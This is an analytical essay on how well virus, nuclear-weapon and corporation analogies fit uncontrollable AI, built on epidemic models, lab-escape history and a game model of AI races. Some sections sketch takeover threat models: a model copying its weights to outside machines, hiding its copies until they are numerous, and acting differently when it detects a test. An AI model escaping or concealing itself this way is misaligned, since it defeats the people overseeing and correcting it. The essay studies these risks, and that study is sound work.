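# Viruses, nuclear weapons and corporations as analogies for uncontrollable AI, and how well they hold

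## What the analogies claim and how to test them

Many people who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that companies will build AI systems that humans cannot control. The systems that worry them most do not exist yet, so they often compare them to things people already know, such as a virus that escapes from a laboratory, a nuclear weapon, a corporation that serves its own ends, or a species cleverer than its keepers. Others respond with their own comparisons, usually to ordinary tools. Whether these comparisons tell us much about AI depends on facts about both things compared, and on when reasoning by analogy works at all, which is an older question in philosophy.

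Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. "It's like nuclear weapons. If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," he said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likened AI to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out. In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, by Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023), he compared it to "a second advanced species on this planet" and to a fire that "could just get out of control very easily". Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested corporations as an analogy in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*, recorded in March 2023. She said that corporations consist of people but often don't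 pursue "something like an uncomplicated average of the goals and desires" of those people.

These speakers argued for different conclusions. Hinton's was partly hopeful. In a CNN interview reported in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023), he reasoned that since everyone loses if AI takes over, the United States and China ought to be able to agree on limits. He made the same case for international collaboration in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. Carlsmith argued that a civilisation that loses control of such a fire cannot recover. Cotra raised corporations after her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why anyone should fear an AI model when nobody fears that the economy will rebel. She replied that plenty of people do fear it. So nobody can check the claim that "AI is like a nuclear weapon" without also knowing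 what the speaker thinks follows from it.

### The systems in question

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program repeatedly measures how well the model does on some task, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have helped, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A chatbot is first trained this way to predict the next word of a text, but at that stage it is not very useful. Cotra explained that if you ask such a model why the sky is blue, it may just reply with more questions, such as why it rains or why it is dark at night, because the internet is full of lists like that. The model is then trained further, with people rating its answers.

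Engineers fully understand each small operation inside a model because they wrote it, but they largely don't understand why the model as a whole does what it does. A model is also easy to move, since anyone with a copy of its weights and enough compute (hardware and time) can run it.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching the web or writing and running code, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. People arguing about "advanced AI" switch between these two meanings. It helps to check which one a speaker means each time, because agents already exist and researchers can run experiments on them.

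Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Containment is keeping the system, and any copies of it, where its operators want them. Either can exist without the other. An aligned model's weights may be on a thousand strangers' computers, and a model with harmful aims may be confined to one machine.

### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on losing control of AI never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. A lottery winner was not in control either, because they had an attainable goal but no reliable way of achieving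 it.

They then give four things that anyone in control needs:

1. The ability to set goals, and to reset them when circumstances change.
2. A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats until the goal is reached.
3. Enough variety of response to deal with whatever gets in the way. The term in cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, is "requisite variety". It covers raw power but also speed, reach and the range of options the decision-maker will consider.
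4. Parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole, and fit each other's.

Some of Chin and colleagues' examples are mundane. An Air Canada chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy, which is a failure of the fourth kind, where a part works against the whole. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence would lack variety, because more disturbances would arrive than the judges could deal with. No AI system gains control of anything in the court example. Chin and colleagues emphasize that people can lose control through disruption alone, and that systems far short of superintelligence can cause it.

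The definition is about people getting what they want, and control over a machine matters only as a means to that. Most of the AI debate is about controlling the machine itself. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking said that controlling another agent would require understanding what it is doing, being able to change its goals or what it may do, and being able to refuse it or turn it off. He worried that each of these gets harder as the gap in speed, size or complexity grows. The two senses of control overlap if people's goals come to depend on AI systems, because being in control then includes being able to correct or stop those systems.

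Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or group and applies to goals at a particular level. Chin and colleagues stress that one group may have control of a situation in which another has lost it, and that losing a minor goal need not mean losing the larger one it served. They also let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "reliable". That is sensible, but it makes learning from history harder. In an epidemic, for example, health authorities may have failed if the goal was to stop the disease from spreading at all, but succeeded if it was to keep hospitals from overflowing. The goal has to be fixed before anyone looks at the record, because otherwise people can choose modest or ambitious goals to support whatever they already want to show about human control of dangerous technologies.

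According to one school of social theory, this kind of control is largely an illusion. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but never steer it, and can at best observe how it works and shape its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that, by their own definition, someone who shapes conditions and reliably gets the desired result is in control, if imperfectly. This looks right, and it matters especially for corporations, which outsiders mostly influence through constraints and incentives and rarely by command.

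### Which kind of control each comparison is about

According to the virus argument, AI that copied itself would be hard to contain, because by the time anyone noticed, there would be more copies than anyone could deal with. In terms of the four requirements, sensing would come too late and the available responses would be too few. A virus needs no intentions to spread this way, which is why CGP Grey, who makes educational videos, prefers to compare AI to a biological weapon. *AI as a powerful meme, via CGP Grey* quotes him as saying that "no one is debating the intent of a lab-created smallpox strain". On this view, whether AI systems think or want anything is a distraction when deciding what to do about them.

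A bomb has no aims of its own and does what its holder wants, so the danger of nuclear weapons lies in the people who hold them. The task is to restrain many holders and would-be holders, each with their own reasons to go ahead. That restraint could fail because governments have conflicting goals and because they may be unable to check on one another. Hinton saw this difficulty in his own comparison. In the CNN interview quoted by BigDATAwire, he said he had not signed a petition to halt AI work because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped, and "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it".

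Unlike a virus or a bomb, a corporation sets goals. Shareholders, customers and the public all want something from it, and it is hard to make it serve their goals when it has its own. Chin and colleagues treat corporations as goal-setters in a purely functional sense, in which a company can "want" to maximise shareholder value without being conscious. They are willing to treat an AI system the same way if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. The corporation argument is therefore about aligning a part that is itself a capable agent.

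Carlsmith's comparison of AI to a second species raises all of these problems and adds the possibility that humans lose the power to set the goals at all.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others, and it can make another worse. Suppose a company trained a model that always did exactly what its user asked. That would solve the corporation problem, but a thief who copied the weights would have a model that did exactly what the thief asked, which would make the weapon problem more serious. Or suppose a model had harmful aims but no means of copying itself or reaching other computers. The corporation argument would still apply to it, though the virus argument would not. I suspect people who disagree about whether AI is controllable are sometimes answering different questions.

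### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from likenesses people already accept between two systems and reasons from them that the two are alike in some other respect as well. The familiar system is the source and the one we want to know about is the target. Schematically:

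- The source has features $P_1, \dots, P_n$, and it also has feature $Q$.
- The target has $P_1, \dots, P_n$.
- So the target probably has $Q$ too.

The premises of an argument by analogy never guarantee its conclusion. They support it more or less strongly, and most philosophical work on analogy has tried to explain what makes that support stronger or weaker.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A computer program and a virus particle are made of different materials, but they can still be analogous if the relations match, for instance if each copy makes further copies faster than anyone removes them. Listing more similarities adds little support to the comparison. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* notes that two objects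 may share many properties without this giving any reason to expect some other particular property in both, so the argument needs further premises.

The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of a source and a target into three groups. The positive analogy consists of features the two are known to share, the negative analogy of features known to belong to only one of them, and the neutral analogy of features whose status is still unknown. The interesting inferences are all about the neutral analogy, since they could teach us something new.

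For example, a cook who has never seen an oil fire may know that a bucket of water puts out a campfire. When a pan of oil catches fire, the cook sees that it resembles a campfire: both are hot, give off flames and smoke, and can spread to whatever is near. The cook concludes that water will put out the pan too. This is a dangerous mistake. Water puts out burning wood mainly by soaking and cooling it, but it sinks into hot oil, flashes into steam and throws burning oil across the kitchen.

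Now suppose the cook thinks of a candle under an upturned glass. A tiny candle is no more like a blazing pan than a campfire is, but the glass puts the candle out by cutting off fresh air, and burning oil needs air too. So the cook slides a lid over the pan and turns off the heat, and the fire goes out.

The philosopher Paul Bartha gives two conditions that separate these cases. First, in the source, the shared features must clearly produce the inferred one, or at least help explain it. Second, there must be no known difference in the target that would break that connection. The candle argument meets both conditions, because the shared need for air is why the glass works. The campfire argument fails because nothing on the cook's list of likenesses explains why water works on wood. Water works because wood can be soaked and cooled without harm, which isn't true of the oil.

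Applying Bartha's conditions requires knowing why the source behaves as it does. A cook who had only watched campfires go out, without knowing why, could not have told the good argument from the bad one. The causes in historical cases are often unclear too, because several things changed at once and historians disagree about which of them mattered. The honest course is then to name the possible causes and check whether each applies to AI. A bad analogy is also not evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, the fact that water fails on burning oil does not show that burning oil is impossible to put out.

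### Explaining, illustrating and counting cases

Not every comparison is an argument. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy distinguishes using analogies to generate ideas from using them to justify conclusions, but grants that the two uses are hard to separate entirely. In debates about AI, it helps to distinguish three things a speaker may be doing with an analogy.

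Sometimes a speaker uses an analogy to explain a concept. Wiblin, talking to Cotra, compared the training of a neural network to evolution sped up, in which changes that improve performance survive and useless structures wither. Cotra thought this largely accurate, but added that evolution selects a genome, which builds a brain that then learns during the animal's life, whereas AI training adjusts the network directly, with no such second stage. The comparison helps a listener understand training, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what an AI system will want, at least until someone had worked out whether the missing stage matters.

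At other times the speaker wants the listener to feel or picture something. Fortune quotes Hinton comparing humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, which he offered as the best way to understand the danger "emotionally". He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, but called that a "wild guess". The comparison is not evidence for this estimate, and he did not claim that it was.

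The most demanding use of an analogy is to supply a case for a base rate. The speaker reasons that people have handled similar things before, and that the share of those attempts that went badly is a reasonable first guess for AI. This can be a good argument, but it requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule, and the rule must include the cases that went well as well as those that went badly. One vivid disaster is weak evidence about the rate. Within a few minutes, the 80,000 Hours conversation covered octopuses, visiting aliens, a lion cub, chimpanzees raised in human homes, can openers, Google Maps and the economy. With so much to choose from, a speaker can find an analogy for nearly any conclusion, which is one reason some critics want AI analogies kept out of arguments altogether.

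These uses are easy to confuse. A speaker may offer a comparison as an illustration and the listener may take it as evidence, without either of them noticing.

### The test

When people offer a comparison as evidence about control, Bartha's conditions amount to asking what made the source hard or easy to control and whether AI shares that cause.

Cotra used Google Maps to explain why tools behave, in response to people who are calm about AI because they think of it as a tool, and tools do not turn on their makers. Google Maps does what its designers want because a person thought about what it should look like and wrote the code that determines it. AI systems come from what she called "a black box search procedure", so this reason for calm does not apply to them. That seems a fair reply to the tool comparison, but it only removes one reason to trust AI systems and does not establish that they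 will misbehave.

She applied the same reasoning to a comparison closer to her own position. The economy may also move toward ends that no individual wants, but she found it "much less scary" than AI because people understand it better and it has so far moved much more slowly. These are two possible reasons the economy is manageable, and researchers can compare AI systems with it on both.

The half of the question about AI may have no single answer. A model kept on a company's own servers differs from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, in the respects that matter for containment. An answer that was right for the models of 2023 may also be wrong for those of 2026. Cotra expected analogies to be "really leaky", however carefully people chose them, and thought the field needed good empirical tests to tell apart the different ways things could go.

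## AI compared to a virus

A virus can escape human control without anyone intending it. An infected laboratory worker may infect their family within days, and health officials then have to find every infected person, because a single missed case can restart the outbreak. People who compare AI to a virus are thinking of a model that copies its own weights onto computers its developer cannot reach. Carlsmith's engineered virus is one such comparison, and some heads of AI companies now voice a similar fear. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies put more time into safeguards. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities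 in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

The argument starts with containment, which has to fail only once for an AI system to escape. People must then find and delete every copy, and copying software can take much less time than passing on an infection. The system may also change while they are trying to remove it, as a virus can during an outbreak. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues) describes how a virus new to humans comes under strong selection for mutations that help it spread, so an outbreak that a few measures could have stopped at first may later need many more. This happened in the UK with the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus. An AI system that writes code might change itself deliberately, and faster than a virus mutates.

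Each step depends on quantities that epidemiologists can estimate for viruses, so we can say fairly precisely when the argument works.

### When an escape takes hold

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak tends to grow if $R$ is above one and dies out if it is below one. Small outbreaks also depend on luck. Even when $R$ is two, the first infected person may stay at home and infect nobody.

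To work out how much luck matters, suppose the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The chance that a case causes exactly $n$ others is then $e^{-R}R^n/n!$. Let $q$ be the chance that an outbreak starting from one case eventually dies out by itself. This happens if the chains starting from all $n$ new cases die out, which has probability $q^n$. Adding up over every possible $n$ gives

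$$q = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-R}R^n}{n!}\,q^n = e^{R(q-1)}.$$

One solution is always $q = 1$. When $R$ is one or less, it is the only solution, so every outbreak ends. When $R$ is above one, there is a second, smaller solution, which is the actual chance of dying out. This chance is about 0.42 at $R = 1.5$ and 0.20 at $R = 2$, so even a virus whose cases double with each round of infection has a one in five chance of dying out after a single escape.

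With ten independent escapes at $R = 1.5$, however, the chance that all of them die out is only $0.42^{10}$, or about one in 6,000. The claim that a self-copying thing needs to escape only once is therefore partly right. The first few escapes may die out, but if $R$ is above one and escapes keep happening, one of them will take hold.

The Poisson assumption makes an outbreak after repeated escapes look more certain than it often is. Thompson and colleagues note that for a range of pathogens, a small share of infected people cause a large share of the infections. Suppose nine cases in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15 people on average. $R$ is still 1.5, but the chance that a single escape dies out is now about 94 percent, and the chance that ten escapes all die out is about 55 percent. Escaped AI models might behave more like this if most copies landed on machines where they could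 do little and a few landed in large data centres.

The ten escapes may not be independent either. People usually tighten security after the first one, but ten copies of one model would look for the same weaknesses, so whatever let the first one out might let out the rest.

Below one, the arithmetic is more comforting. One case leads to $R$ further cases on average, then $R^2$, and so on, and the total is

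$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

An outbreak that starts from one case averages two cases in total at $R = 0.5$, ten at $R = 0.9$ and a hundred at $R = 0.99$. An escape still does damage, but the damage is limited on average and shrinks fast as $R$ falls. A developer who cannot prevent every escape can therefore still be safe if something outside the laboratory keeps $R$ well below one and a handful of copies cannot do unacceptable harm.

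An outbreak that fades out by chance does not show that anyone could have stopped it. Thompson and colleagues treat this as a fundamentally different outcome from control, because it can happen without any public health measures. Similarly, if an escaped program crashes on the first server it reaches, the crash does not show that anyone could have stopped the program.

### Why SARS stopped and influenza did not

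SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to several countries in early 2003 and killed at least 800 people. Health authorities had no vaccine or effective treatment, but they stopped it within months by isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked why these measures had worked and whether they would work again.

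Their answer depends on two numbers. One is $R_0$, the value of $R$ before anyone responds and while nobody is immune. The other is $\theta$ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before an infected person has symptoms, or from people who never get any. Isolation can only prevent the rest. If health workers isolate a fraction $\varepsilon$ of people as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls to

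$$R = R_0(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\theta).$$

With perfect isolation, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $R = R_0\theta$, so the outbreak shrinks if

$$\theta < \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

In words, isolation is enough only if each person infects fewer than one other, on average, before anyone can tell that they are ill.

Fraser and colleagues then estimated both numbers for four viruses from published studies.

| Virus | $R_0$ | $\theta$ | What the model predicts |
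|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | under 20% | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | at most 21 | 30% to 50% | Very hard to stop even with both |
| HIV | at most about 5 | over 80% | Both would have done little early on |

SARS patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. With the least favourable figures, $R_0 = 4$ and $\theta = 0.11$, isolating every patient perfectly reduces $R$ to 0.44. Isolating 90 percent of them reduces it to about 0.8, which is still low enough for the epidemic to shrink. If health workers isolate only three quarters, $R$ is about 1.3 and the epidemic grows. The virus was therefore controllable, but only if health workers isolated enough patients.

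Influenza is closer to the borderline than the table suggests. With $\theta$ between 30 and 50 percent, perfect isolation works if $R_0$ is below about two, and later estimates for most influenza pandemics fall below two. In practice, isolation fails because influenza progresses too quickly. Symptoms appear about two days after infection and people are infectious for only three or four days, so someone who feels unwell at work and finishes the day before going home has already used up much of the time in which isolation could prevent infections. Fraser and colleagues count infections during such delays as part of $\theta$, because they too happen before anyone isolates the patient.

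The virus that later caused COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus, but it killed millions of people and still circulates. Thompson and colleagues think a key reason is that people without symptoms cause a substantial share of infections. They add that mass testing can partly make up for this because it finds infected people who have no symptoms.

For AI, $\theta$ would be the share of copying that happens before operators notice a copy and shut it down. A model that set off alarms as soon as it reached a new machine would be like SARS, and one that ran undetected for months would be like HIV, which spread widely even though it is not very transmissible. Speed would also matter. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time of an outbreak as roughly $\ln(2)\,T_g/(R_0-1)$, where $T_g$ is the average time from one infection to the next. At $R_0 = 2$, a disease with a $T_g$ of three days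 doubles about every two days, while a program that took an hour to copy itself would double about every 40 minutes. If nobody responded until the next morning, the program would already have doubled many times.

### Escapes from laboratories, and the end of smallpox

Laboratories have let dangerous viruses out several times. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease. Nobody has settled how the virus reached her. She died the following month. Her mother also caught it but survived, and health officials stopped the outbreak by vaccinating and quarantining people the two women had met.

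SARS escaped from laboratories more than once after the epidemic had ended. Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan caught it at work in 2003 but didn't infect anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, researchers at the national virology institute caught it, and one of them started a chain of transmission. Nine people fell ill, and one of them, a researcher's mother, died before isolation and contact tracing ended the outbreak.

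The most serious case, and the least certain, began in 1977, when a strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared from humans about twenty years earlier turned up in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate steadily as they circulate, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident or come from a trial of a live-virus vaccine that its makers had not weakened enough, but nobody has shown which. Either way, people had probably released a virus they could not recall, and its descendants circulated for some thirty years.

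Smaller accidents are common. Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports from 2000 to 2021 for *The Lancet Microbe* and counted 309 infections acquired in laboratories and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. A single kind of salmonella caused about half of the infections. The true numbers must be higher, because many accidents never reach a journal or a newspaper. The accident rate is unknown because nobody knows how many experiments had no accident.

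But vaccination eradicated smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967 and declared the disease gone in 1980, three years after the last natural case, in Somalia. In many places, vaccinators stopped the virus from spreading without reaching everybody, by finding people with the rash and vaccinating those around them.

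On this record, containment in the strict sense fails fairly regularly, even when the staff are experts who have every reason to be careful because they are often the first to fall ill. This supports the first step of the argument about AI. There is much less support for the next step, that people cannot recover from an escape. They recovered from the smallpox and SARS escapes but apparently failed to in 1977, as one would expect from $R_0$, $\theta$ and speed.

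The eradication of smallpox is a weak precedent for eliminating an escaped AI system. Smallpox had no animal hosts, it caused a rash that anyone could recognise, and a cheap vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Even so, eradication came nearly two centuries after the first vaccine. Someone who expects people to eliminate an escaped AI system would need to explain how they would find the computers it was running on and protect other computers from it.

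Whether a virus can be controlled also depends on what counts as control. Thompson and colleagues describe three possible aims: ending transmission in an area, keeping $R$ below one, or keeping severe cases below some tolerable number. Smallpox transmission has ended everywhere, which meets the strictest aim. Well-vaccinated countries arguably meet the loosest aim for COVID-19, and that may be enough for a disease that has become milder for most people. It would not be enough for an AI system if a few remaining copies could do catastrophic harm.

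### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Another version of the virus comparison concerns the people who create the danger. In Persuasion's *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*, Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, defines gain-of-function research as any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, usually through a genetic change. The controversy is about a small category of these experiments, which make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In the best-known case, researchers took a strain of H5N1 bird flu that had killed a large fraction of the few people it infected, and altered it until it spread readily through the air. They wanted to learn which genetic features enable a virus to cause a pandemic, so that others could recognise those features in nature.

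Lipsitch sees three dangers in such work. The new virus could infect a laboratory worker and spread from there, someone could steal it, or others could use the findings to make it. Each danger has a counterpart in AI. A model might copy itself to outside computers, a thief might take the weights, or a less careful developer might use a published training method. Some AI companies argue that making powerful AI safe requires building and studying it, much as the virologists argued that preparing for a pandemic virus requires having one.

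Some virologists doubt that making dangerous new viruses has real benefits. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes essays for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks scientists have a duty to study dangerous viruses that already exist. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, scientists could reassure the public because earlier research had shown that it doesn't spread easily between people. But in *Headwinds and harm* he challenges those who defend making new viruses to name one experiment of this kind that has helped to develop a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine. He welcomes the stricter policy that the US government published in the summer of 2026.

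The comparison with this research is useful for listing what could go wrong with AI but less useful for deciding what to forbid, because AI development only partly resembles it. A virologist who makes a flu strain more transmissible chooses that property, even if the result is hard to predict. AI developers mostly train models to be more capable in general, and dangerous abilities can emerge along with useful ones. Researchers come closest to the H5N1 experiment when they deliberately train or prompt a model to hack or copy itself in order to study the danger. Banning those experiments would not affect ordinary AI development, but banning everything that might produce dangerous abilities would cover much of the industry. Companies can also sell a more capable model, unlike an enhanced flu virus, so AI developers have a much stronger reason to continue and the public has more to lose from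 a ban.

In *Regulate or die!*, the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum (2026) observes that the alarm about superintelligence echoes the alarm about gain-of-function research, and asks whether the warnings are overblown. He says he is in no position to judge, but points out that new technologies have set off hysteria before and that sceptics regard talk of danger as good marketing for companies about to sell shares to the public. Most of his essay is about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a different question from whether AI itself would spread like a virus. He grants that the absence of a biological disaster so far does not mean that none will come.

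His doubts are reasonable, but they concern the motives of the people giving the warnings and don't change $R$ or $\theta$. In virology, the researchers who do the risky work tend to play down its dangers while outsiders raise them, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the heads of the companies building it. Those warnings could be marketing or sincere worry, and we can't tell which from the comparison with virology.

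Honigsbaum quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen accusing AI companies of inventing bioweapon fears to evade regulation. A month later, Rasmussen (2026) used the virus comparison to criticise them in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire that retells that year's AI security incidents as events at virus laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a rival, others turn up abroad, the laboratories boast about how dangerous their creations are, and no regulator steps in. She says that real virologists work under institutional, local, national and sometimes international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. Lipsitch and Wain-Hobson would dispute the claim about catastrophic risks, but her argument about AI holds even if they are right. In her view, people who would demand outside oversight of a laboratory with repeated leaks have no good reason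 to demand less of an AI company. This argument does not depend on escaped AI spreading like a disease.

### What an AI system needs, and what a virus lacks

The equations above apply to anything whose copies make further copies, including AI systems, but the values of $R$ and $\theta$ may be completely different for AI than for viruses.

Viruses and AI models differ most obviously in the hosts they can use. A respiratory virus can use almost any human body that is not immune to it. The largest AI models need several specialised chips with enough memory to hold their weights, so they cannot run on an ordinary laptop. An escaped model would have to steal or rent suitable machines, whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice the missing computing power. In Rasmussen's satire the first leaked virus outgrows its resources and dies, and an escaped model could fail in the same way if it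 ran short of hardware. The scarcity of hosts should hold $R$ down, though less so as developers fit more ability into smaller models. A copy running in one data centre could also break into ordinary computers elsewhere without running on them.

The owner of a server can also remove a copy of an AI by shutting the server down and wiping its memory, while doctors have no equivalent way to clear a virus from a patient. Replacing an infected machine costs some money and is annoying, but quarantine keeps people from their work and families for days or weeks. However, only whoever controls the machine can wipe or replace it, and that person may not know about the copy or may want to keep it.

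Developers could also study an escaped model, because they would normally still have an exact copy. They could run it thousands of times in a closed test to learn what it does and what traces it leaves. Virologists grow viruses in laboratories for similar reasons, but they cannot ethically release one among people to see how it spreads. The developers' advantage is limited because nobody fully understands what the weights do, and a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

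The claim that escaped copies would change under pressure is weaker for AI than for viruses. Viruses mutate because copying their genes introduces errors, and selection favours the errors that help them spread. Computers copy files exactly, so a million copies of a model would all have the same weights, with no differences for selection to act on unless a copy altered itself or someone retrained it. An AI agent can, however, change its tactics without changing its weights, for instance by trying another password when the first fails.

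An AI system's ability to plan could outweigh all of these advantages. SARS had a low $\theta$, and the virus could not respond to the isolation wards by spreading earlier. An AI system that can plan could make its copies first and do nothing noticeable until there were enough of them. In that case $\theta$ would be close to one, and the condition $\theta < 1/R_0$ would fail for practically any $R_0$ above one. People would then have to find copies that were trying to hide, which epidemiologists have never had to do. The successes against SARS and smallpox are therefore weak evidence that people could contain an AI system that plans to evade them, although they are better evidence about one that copies itself blindly.

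Because of the same difference, developers can try to train a model that would not copy itself even if it had the chance, an option people never had with viruses. How well they can do this is a question about alignment, and the history of disease doesn't help answer it. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other machines, and these tests can provide values of $R$ and $\theta$ that studying viruses cannot.

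### Manheim's objection and the replies

David Manheim, who works on both biological and AI risk, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences matter more than the similarities and that people should mostly stop making the comparison. Pathogens attack bodies, which hardly change, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could attack computers, infrastructure, political systems and courts, few of which were built to resist it. Governments and laboratories also have decades of experience in limiting biological accidents, as well as rules about what to report and to whom. AI had almost no equivalent when Manheim wrote.

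One reader pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another, who knew immunology, said that few people in the field would call it well understood, and that the answer to most practical questions is "it depends." Manheim replied that biologists have accepted ways to find out, such as laboratory tests followed by clinical trials, while AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it. This is his best point, though closed tests of AI models provide some evidence about safety before release.

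His points about funding and reporting rules, by contrast, describe institutions at a particular time. Virology once lacked such institutions too, and governments can create them for AI without any change in AI itself. As another commenter noticed, nearly all the differences he lists also make AI look harder to control than disease, so the flaws in the analogy don't imply that the risk is small.

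A commenter called Steve replied that no analogy is helpful or unhelpful in general. He used himself and Manheim as an example. The two men are nearly identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels but may have little in common in one about films, so whether their similarities are more compelling than their differences depends on the purpose of the comparison. He would judge each use of the comparison between AI and pathogens by whether it relies on a way in which the two are alike. Manheim answered that careful people already do this, but that in his experience most people who compare AI to disease do not.

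Steve is right about the logic, which is close to Bartha's, and Manheim may well be right about how people talk. Steve and Manheim also disagreed less than it first seemed. Manheim was happy for someone to say that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposed the general claim that "AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do". That claim is flawed regardless of what is true of AI, because pathogens differ so much. Anyone who makes it has to say whether they mean SARS, which people stopped in months without a vaccine, or influenza, which they have never stopped.

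## AI compared to nuclear weapons

Unlike influenza, which spreads without anyone deciding that it should, nuclear weapons exist because governments chose to build them. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may therefore be worried about governments and companies that keep developing AI because they expect their rivals to. Hinton made this argument when he explained why he had not signed the petition to halt AI work.

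Others compare AI to nuclear technology because some failures of either would be irreversible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), for instance, bases the comparison on this shared consequence rather than on physics.

Still others compare AI to a nuclear reactor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, compares AI development to a chain reaction, which feeds itself and can grow too fast for its operators to control.

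Arguments that compare AI to nuclear weapons can be about a race between governments, an irreversible accident or a runaway process, and each needs different evidence. Judging the risk of a race requires knowing what governments want, and judging the risk of an irreversible accident requires knowing what can go wrong. A runaway process depends on quantities that researchers can try to measure.

### Racing when everyone may lose

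A small model shows how Hinton could reasonably hope for an agreement with China and still doubt that a halt would work.

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to race or stop. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The finished system escapes control with probability $p$, in which case both governments lose $L$. Otherwise the winner gains $W$ and the other loses $D$. If both stop, neither gains or loses anything.

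A government whose rival has stopped can expect $(1-p)W - pL$ from racing alone. This is negative if

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the government should stop once it thinks $p$ is above 10 percent. But if the rival races, stopping gives up the chance of winning without removing the danger, because the rival's system may escape too. Racing is then better by $(1-p)(W+D)/2$, however large $L$ is.

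When $p$ is above the threshold, each government would stop if it were sure the other would, and race otherwise. Hinton's worry about verification matters most in this case. Below the threshold, each prefers to race whatever the other does, and verification helps only if a treaty also punishes whoever breaks it. Much therefore depends on what governments believe about $p$, and they may disagree.

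The model leaves out that haste probably raises $p$. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

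The history of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to an AI race whose winner would probably lose control of its system. A bomb has no aims and does not escape from its owner, so a government that built one first got what it wanted. A government that expected to lose control of its AI would have less reason to race. Anyone who claims both that rivals will race regardless and that the winner would lose control has to explain why the racing governments don't believe the second claim.

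A government may also compete with its own companies for control. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarises an argument by Thompson, a technology analyst, about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Dario Amodei claims, its makers cannot expect to decide how governments use it, any more than a private company that had developed nuclear weapons could. He is describing how states behave, not endorsing the Pentagon's conduct. His argument covers only who gives the orders. A government that took over an AI company would gain authority over its staff but would still have to get the AI system to do what it wanted.

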